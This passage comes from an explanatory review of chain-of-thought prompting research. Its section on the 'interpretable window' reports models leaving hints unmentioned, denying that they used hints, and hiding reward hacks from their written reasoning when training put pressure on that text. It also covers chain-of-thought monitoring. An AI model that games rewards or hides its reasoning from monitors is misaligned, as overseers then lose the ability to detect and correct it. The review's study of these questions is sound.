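Wang and colleagues say the exemplars with invalid reasoning kept more than 80% of the performance. But those exemplars kept only about 73% of the gain over the standard prompt (24.1 of 33.1 points), which is still a large share given that their reasoning was invalid.

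Invalid reasoning in the exemplars does lower accuracy, though. On 196 problems, only one of the two prompts led to a correct answer. It was the prompt with valid exemplars in 134 cases and the one with invalid exemplars in 62, a split too lopsided to be luck. Wang and colleagues nonetheless thought a systematic difference between the two conditions was unlikely, partly because the model's solutions looked alike and contained the same kinds of error. The solutions did differ systematically in accuracy, even if they may not have differed in style.

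When the model got the right answer after reading exemplars with invalid reasoning, its own reasoning was almost always sound, so it evidently did not copy the logic it saw. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned most of the ability in training, and that the exemplars mainly show it the form its output should take, with ordered steps that are relevant to the question. Their results concern what the exemplars teach, and do not show that the model's own steps have no effect on its answer. The ablations that change what the model itself writes are better evidence on whether those steps matter.

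### What writing adds to a single pass

There is a theoretical reason to expect written steps to help where dots cannot. All of these models are transformers, which compute each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that needs the result of another must happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps fit into one pass. Writing the steps down gets around this limit because the next pass can start from a result the model has already written.

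In the coin-flip task, for example, a model that answers immediately has to work out in a single pass whether the total number of flips is odd. If the model writes "heads" or "tails" after each person's turn, it needs only the last word written and the next person's action to work out each step.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) proves that written steps can expand the range of problems a transformer can solve, if it has a fixed number of layers and stores its numbers with a fixed number of bits. Without written steps, such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with fixed depth and polynomial size. Telling whether a long list contains an odd number of flips is a well-known problem outside AC⁰. If the transformer can write *T* steps first, it can solve anything that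 a circuit of *T* gates can, provided its internal vectors grow slightly with the length of the input. Roughly, each written token can record the output of one gate.

The number of steps also matters. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that transformers gain little computational power if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which would be around ten steps for an input of 1,000 tokens. Transformers gain much more power on sequential problems if the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length.

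A dot is the same symbol whatever the model has just computed, so it carries no result into the next pass. Pfau and colleagues note that a transformer is limited to the same class of parallel problems with a very large number of dots as with none. Dots can help with 3SUM because the model can check all the pairs at the same time.

These results concern what some setting of the parameters could compute as problems grow without limit. They don't show that training finds such a setting, or that LaMDA needed one. A GSM8K problem takes only a few steps, and large models have dozens of layers. PaLM 540B solved the short version of the coin-flip task with standard prompting. In experiments, Li and colleagues did find that chains of thought greatly improved accuracy on tasks that resist parallel computation, such as repeated squaring, especially in transformers with few layers. For word problems,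 the theory makes the step-by-step explanation plausible, but confirming it requires other evidence.

### Reading LaMDA's solutions

Some of the evidence comes from Wei and colleagues, who checked by hand the chains of thought for 50 GSM8K problems that LaMDA 137B had answered correctly. According to the main text, the reasoning was sound in all but two, which reached the right answer by coincidence, but the appendix reports only one such case. A caption in the appendix gives the number of imperfect solutions as seven, which fits two coincidences plus the five minor flaws listed there, but the appendix prints only six. This may be left over from a mistake that Sid Maxwell spotted.

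The appendix includes an example in which LaMDA reached the correct answer by coincidence. Of 36 penguins, a third go swimming and another third go into a cave, and the problem asks how many are left. LaMDA worked out that each group has 12 penguins and answered 12, without subtracting the two groups from 36. The answer was correct because the remaining third also has 12 penguins.

The standard for "sound" reasoning was fairly generous. In one problem, guests leave 14 of 40 pieces of pie, and the question is how many they took. LaMDA wrote that the guests ate 14 and that 26 were left, then answered 26. Wei and colleagues count this reasoning as correct but with the meaning inverted. A stricter reader could call the reasoning wrong even though the final number is right.

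Wei et al. read 50 solutions with wrong answers. In 8% of them the only error was a miscalculation, in 16% the model used a wrong number in otherwise correct reasoning, and in 22% it left out one step. The other 54% needed substantial correction, mostly because the model had misunderstood the question.

The printed errors are quite good evidence that the answer depends on the steps, perhaps better than the correct solutions. In a problem about the number of thorns on 3 bushes with 25 roses each and 8 thorns per rose, LaMDA wrote 3 × 25 × 8 = 300 and answered 300, half the true figure. In a problem about two recipes, it calculated that the longer one has 40 instructions, left out the 20 in the other, and answered 40. In both cases the final answer repeats the mistake in the steps. However, these are selected examples, and Wei and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

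Wei et al. also warn against extending the result to other kinds of question. A model is unlikely to hit the right number by accident when any number is possible, but it can easily reach the right answer to a yes-no or multiple-choice question through bad reasoning. All of the paper's commonsense benchmarks except the date and robot tasks use yes-no or multiple-choice questions.

### The "interpretable window"

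Wei and colleagues claimed that a chain of thought provides an "interpretable window" into the model's behavior, though it does not fully explain the computation. This claim is separate from accuracy. A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that it reports what led the model to its answer. A model can depend on every step it writes and still leave out something that influenced which steps it wrote.

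Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated such an omission in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by adding text to the prompt that pointed towards a particular answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the added text shifted the models' answers significantly, but their written reasoning did not mention it. Someone reading only the reasoning would have seen just an argument for the answer. Wei and colleagues added no such text, so their manual check could not have revealed the problem.

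Even models trained specifically to write long chains of thought can misreport how they reached an answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes later work in which such models said they saw no hint in the question, although their answers showed that they had used one.

Training can also make the text less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the findings in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, the share of reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Talk of hacking fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. If the hacks themselves rose by that much, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common.

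In a comparable run without that pressure, such talk stayed roughly constant, which suggests the pressure was the cause. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the 36.4% is not an estimate of how Gemini normally behaves. But the result agrees with an earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, which found that moderate pressure of this kind improved behaviour, but too much led models to hide their intent while still hacking.

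The same figures also support reading the written reasoning, since the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its hacks at the start of the run. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that checking a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking only its actions and outputs. The paper behind that page, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, adds that this may not hold under other training methods or with further scaling.

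Models seem less able to leave steps out of their written reasoning when the task is harder. Arav Dhoot repeated an experiment by Emmons and colleagues, using 11 models from six families. Models often followed a simple hint without saying so. When using the hint took some computation, they did this hardly more often than the baseline rate. The theory of serial computation predicts this, because a model that needs to write down intermediate results is less able to leave them out.

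*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the test itself, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. An account can be incomplete without being false, and no short text could list everything that affected an answer. This is a fair objection to treating every unmentioned hint as deception, but it is weaker when the text omits what the reader most needs to know, such as a reward hack. If a chain of thought describes misbehaviour, that is strong evidence of it, but a chain of thought that mentions none is much weaker evidence that none occurred.

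### Is it reasoning?

Wei and colleagues write that a chain of thought emulates the thought processes of human reasoners, but they leave open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'", even though the paper's title uses the word.

People still disagree about whether chain-of-thought prompting elicits reasoning. Reisner's headline in *The Atlantic* put the word "reasoning" in quotation marks, and Stechly and colleagues doubt that models learn general procedures from worked examples. But Li and colleagues say that chains of thought give transformers a kind of computation they otherwise lack.

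These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they use different standards for reasoning. One standard is using earlier results to work out later ones. A model that writes "23 − 20 = 3" and then adds 6 to the 3 meets it, and the ablations suggest that the model often has to write the first result to get the second. The other standard is having a method that still works when the problem gets longer. GPT-4-Turbo didn't meet that standard in 2024, but a stronger model could, even if its written steps left out some of what influenced its answer.

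## Whether the worked examples are needed, and how the paper was taken up

The claim that a few exemplars are enough would mean little if it held only for certain exemplars. Earlier researchers had raised GPT-3's accuracy on SST-2, which involves classifying film reviews as positive or negative, from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4% just by reordering the exemplars. Wei and colleagues therefore checked how much their own results depended on who wrote the exemplars.

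### Exemplars by other hands

One author wrote the reasoning in the eight math exemplars. Two others, told only to set out the steps, then wrote their own versions for the same questions. The original writer also made a more concise version, which cut one solution from four short sentences to two. The team took three more sets of eight solved problems from GSM8K's training data.

| Exemplars given to LaMDA 137B | GSM8K | MAWPS |
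|---|---|---|
| Answers only (standard) | 6.5 | 43.2 |
| Original author | 14.3 | 57.9 |
| Second author | 15.5 | 58.2 |
| Third author | 17.6 | 60.1 |
| Original author, terse | 11.1 | 59.6 |
| GSM8K solutions, three sets | 12.6, 12.7, 12.6 | 53.9, 60.9, 54.2 |

All the exemplar sets beat standard prompting, so the effect doesn't depend on one person's phrasing. But its size varies: the best and worst sets are 6.5 points apart on GSM8K, almost as much as the original exemplars gained over standard prompting (7.8 points). The authors evidently didn't pick their best-scoring set for the main results, since the third author's exemplars would have added 3.3 points. Exemplars from GSM8K had no advantage on GSM8K.

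The coin-flip task was much more sensitive to the exemplars. LaMDA scored 99.6% with the original author's exemplars, 77.5% with the second author's and 71.4% with the third's, against about 50% for standard prompting. With the third author's set, just reordering the exemplars produced a standard deviation of 11 points. Wei and colleagues suspect that several exemplars in a row with the same answer bias the model towards that answer.

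In another trial, the model had to reverse a list of five items. Two co-authors tried hard but could not write exemplars that worked. A third wrote a set that let the model solve the task perfectly. Without that set, the team might have concluded that the model couldn't reverse a list.

### One sentence instead of eight examples

In May 2022, four months after the first version of the paper, Kojima and colleagues dropped the exemplars. Their method prompts the model twice. The first prompt is the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model continues with its reasoning. The second repeats the first prompt and the reasoning, then adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" so that the model finishes with a number. Worked exemplars make the second prompt unnecessary because they show the model how to end its answer.

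The GPT-3 model in this table is text-davinci-002.

| Prompt | GPT-3, MultiArith | GPT-3, GSM8K | PaLM 540B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7 | 10.4 | 12.5 |
| Eight exemplars, answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 | 17.9 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 | 43.0 |
| Eight exemplars with chains of thought | 93.0 | 48.7 | 56.9 |

On both benchmarks, the sentence alone gave GPT-3 about four fifths of the improvement over the bare question that the eight worked exemplars gave. For PaLM it was about two thirds. On GSM8K, two worked exemplars scored 41.3%, barely more than the sentence. "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" had not reported any scores for the bare question, so readers couldn't tell how much of the gain came from showing the model what to do and how much came from getting it to write steps. Kojima's results suggest that getting it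 to write steps accounted for most of the gain.

Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on MultiArith and found that various wordings helped if they encouraged reasoning. The nine phrases that did so scored between 45.7% and 78.7%. One of them, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", came from Reynolds and McDonell's 2021 paper and scored 72.2%. The other seven did not help. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, about the same as no phrase.

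Exemplars from the wrong kind of task can work less well than the sentence "Let's think step by step." GPT-3 scored only 27.0% on MultiArith with exemplars from CSQA, a commonsense test, against 88.2% with arithmetic exemplars. On AQuA, the CSQA exemplars lowered the score much less, from 39.0% with matching exemplars to 31.9%. CSQA and AQuA are both multiple-choice, so Kojima and colleagues infer that the model picks up the answer format from the exemplars more than the nature of the task. That fits the finding that exemplars with invalid reasoning still work fairly well.

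Exemplars kept some advantages over the single sentence "Let's think step by step." Given only that sentence, the model sometimes reached the right answer, then continued reasoning and changed it to a wrong one. At other times it only rephrased the question. On questions about everyday knowledge, the sentence helped no more than exemplars do. Adding it lowered GPT-3's score on CSQA from 68.8% to 64.6%.

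### Voting over many chains

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, also improved the method without changing the exemplars. They had the model solve each problem many times and took the most common answer. Six of the eight authors had also worked on the chain-of-thought paper.

Suppose someone's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, and the question is how much she earns. Three sampled chains might run:

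- 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs, and 9 × 2 = 18.
- 2 × (16 − 4 − 3) = 26.
- 16 − 3 = 13, then 13 − 4 = 9, and 9 × 2 = 18.

The answer with the most votes is 18. The method relies on correct solutions agreeing more often than incorrect ones, because mistakes can lead to many different answers.

Greedy decoding, which the 2022 paper used, follows a single chain. But the probability of an answer *a* to question *x*, given exemplars *E*, is a sum over every chain of thought *c* that could lead to it:

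p(*a* | *E*, *x*) = Σ_*c* p(*c*, *a* | *E*, *x*).

The answer from the greedy chain may not be the one with the highest total probability across all chains that lead to it. There are too many possible chains to sum over, so self-consistency samples some, usually 40, and counts how often each answer appears.

With the same exemplars as before, voting among the answers raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% and Codex's from 60.1% to 78.0%. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave its chain did not help. With probabilities adjusted for the length of the chain, PaLM scored 74.1%, about the same as with a plain vote, because it gave its good and bad solutions similar probabilities. Without the adjustment, it scored only 59.9%.

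The method takes 40 responses instead of one, and it needs answers that a program can compare. It also can't correct a model that usually makes the same mistake. UL2's accuracy rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

Voting also narrowed the gap between prompting with exemplars and prompting with only "Let's think step by step". When Kojima and colleagues combined voting with that sentence, PaLM scored 70.1% on GSM8K, about 4 points below its score with exemplars and voting. Without voting, the gap was about 14 points.

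### Do later models still need them?

By 2025 many models wrote out their steps without any prompting. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether exemplars still helped such models on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The models were told to put their answers in a box, but the scoring program initially took the last number in each response, so it marked some right answers wrong. Under that scoring, the 2022 exemplars seemed to help on GSM8K, mostly because they fixed the format. When the researchers scored the number in the box instead, the prompt without exemplars did best.

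Every prompt in this study, including those without worked examples, contained "Please reason step by step". The comparison therefore shows that worked examples add little to that instruction, but it doesn't show whether the models needed prompting at all.

Some weaker models still gained clearly from exemplars, including Llama 2 7B, the first Qwen 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. Qwen2.5 1.5B did not, although it is much smaller than the two 7B models, which points to training rather than size as the cause. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models were trained on so many worked solutions that a few more in the prompt add nothing.

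They also conclude that strong models tend to ignore exemplars, since replacing half of the exemplars' tokens with "XXX" usually reduced accuracy only slightly. Their own error counts cast some doubt on this. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without exemplars and 182 with eight, but only 91 of those problems were the same. Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so the errors should have overlapped much more if the model had ignored the exemplars. The exemplars therefore changed what the model wrote, though they didn't make it more accurate.

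Exemplars can even hurt performance. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three 2024 models on GSM8K, one tuned for mathematics (Mathstral) and two general. They gave each model between 1 and 16 exemplars. The last two rows below show the best score from any of those settings, which slightly favors the exemplars.

| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
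|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Exemplars from GSM8K | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| The model's own step-by-step solutions as exemplars | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

Mathstral lost almost ten points when the exemplars were human solutions. Its own solutions caused no such drop, so the loss seems to come from making the model imitate an unfamiliar style. Llama gained 13 points from the human solutions, but the one-sentence instruction raised its score by as much.

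The evidence from Qwen is weaker than the paper suggests. The text gives Qwen's best score with dataset exemplars as 83.4%, five points below its score with the question alone. But the results table lists 87.6%, from a variant in which a second prompt asked the model for its final number. The gap is then one point, about the size of the sampling error on a test of this length. The scores depended heavily on how the researchers extracted answers. With one exemplar, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for the dataset's answer marker and 86.9% for the same solutions when they asked the model for the number.

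None of these three is a reasoning model in the current sense, trained by reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. Most of the evidence on reasoning models concerns the instruction to think step by step rather than worked examples. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked several models 198 PhD-level science questions, 25 times each for every prompt. Compared with asking for a direct answer, "Think step by step" raised scores by 2.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, lowered them by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and took 20 to 80% more time.

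According to The Decoder, OpenAI also told users of its o-series reasoning models to avoid the phrase "think step by step" and to start without examples, adding some only if needed. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises against step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters". *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) found that two small GPT-5 models wrote worse code with chain-of-thought prompts. Its explanation is that training has already taught the models to plan internally, which is plausible but hard to check from outside OpenAI.

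Examples still help when the prompt has to get the model to do something it doesn't already do. On a test of clock and calendar time introduced in *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), Gemma 2 9B scored 12.0% with no examples, 36.8% with two and 41.4% with eight. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), the model had to navigate a graph whose nodes were names of fruit. GPT-6.1 Terra, with its reasoning switched off, exceeded 80% after 32 examples. Those examples showed only answers, without chains of thought, so the result supports few-shot prompting more than it supports the 2022 method.

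Worked examples also remain important for base models, which are trained to predict text but have little or no training as assistants. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes reasoning scores as particularly sensitive to the quality and length of the examples. Longer examples generally helped on MATH-500, but the model's developers left examples out on harder problems because they can limit how long the model reasons.

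### From the prompt into training

Worked exemplars soon became a routine way of testing new models. Pushkin and colleagues point out that the official reports on both Mathstral and Qwen2.5 used them, and by 2024 a review of three conferences had collected more than a thousand comparisons between chains of thought and direct answers. The larger consequence was that developers began to train models to write out their reasoning before answering, as the exemplars did.

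The obstacle was still the cost of written solutions. Wei and colleagues suggested that synthetic data might get around it. Eric Zelikman and colleagues had already tried a version of this in *STaR*, which appeared in March 2022. They prompted a model with a few worked examples and had it solve a large set of problems with known answers. They kept the solutions that reached the right answer, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. When the model failed a problem, they showed it the correct answer and had it write reasoning that led there.

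STaR thus needed a chain-of-thought prompt only at the start. Its filter checks only the final answer, so it would accept a solution like LaMDA's about the penguins, which reached the right answer by luck.

OpenAI's o1 models, from late 2024, took this much further. According to *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that includes a short history, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train them to produce a long chain of thought in which they try out strategies and recognize their own mistakes. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results without showing it how to get them. DeepSeek published more details of its training method in January 2025. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, it told a base model to reason before answering and rewarded correct answers in the right format. It supplied no worked solutions, and the chains grew longer during training. For R1 itself, DeepSeek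 first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand long chains of thought, some obtained by few-shot prompting with a long chain as the example.

The 2022 paper gave evidence that a general-purpose model gets much better at multi-step problems when it writes ordinary language before its answer. That made the written chain an obvious thing to train in later reasoning models such as o1, but the paper did not supply the training method. Ling et al. and Cobbe et al. had already trained models on written solutions, and nothing in the paper's method rewards a good chain over a bad one or gets a model to check its work. Its exemplars are also all short and go straight to the answer, whereas o1 often backtracks after a mistake.

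Jason Wei, the paper's first author, later moved to OpenAI and worked on o1. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, he wrote that the lesson was to stop relying on prompting alone for chains of thought and to train models to produce better ones. Training has since largely replaced relying on prompting alone, and *Exstill* states that "every frontier model now reasons".

### Standard prompting as a lower bound

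Wei and colleagues remark in their discussion that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. A low score shows that the model failed with a particular prompt. Another prompt or method may do better with the same parameters, as eight exemplars, a single added sentence, and a vote among sampled answers all did.

GPT-3 was released in mid-2020, about a year and a half before the first version of the chain-of-thought paper. Newer versions of the model account for part of the later improvement in its scores, but Kojima and colleagues found that the original GPT-3 also did far better on MultiArith when it wrote out its steps. Someone testing GPT-3 with standard prompts in 2020 would have been right to report that it was bad at such problems, but wrong to add that users could get no more out of it. Players of AI Dungeon were finding out that summer that they could.

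This matters most to people who evaluate models when a low score is reassuring, as when a developer tests for a dangerous skill before release. A better prompt requires almost no resources and no access to the parameters, so users can find one after release. The developer's test will then have understated what the model can do for them.

Chain-of-thought prompting can now understate a model's ability. Mistral reported that its Mathstral model scored 77.1% on GSM8K with worked examples, while Pushkin and colleagues got 83.8% by simply asking the question. They also note that a new method looks better than it is when researchers compare it with a baseline prompt that lowers the model's score.

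The lower-bound argument has limits, partly because exemplars can teach a skill as well as elicit one. The exemplars that finally got the model to reverse a list contained a procedure for reversing lists, so it is debatable whether the model "could" do the task before seeing them. Trying many prompts and reporting the best also inflates the score a little, since some prompts score well by chance. "Let's think step by step" was the best of 16 phrases on MultiArith, although it then did well on other benchmarks too.

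On some current models, nobody outside the developer can rerun the 2022 comparison. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra does not support the setting that turns reasoning off, so testers have no direct answer to use as a baseline and must choose how much reasoning to allow. Scores can depend on that choice, as they once did on the exemplars. *Exstill* notes that Gemini 2.5's results in mathematics, coding and science rise with its thinking budget, so a test at a low budget again gives only a lower bound on the model's ability.
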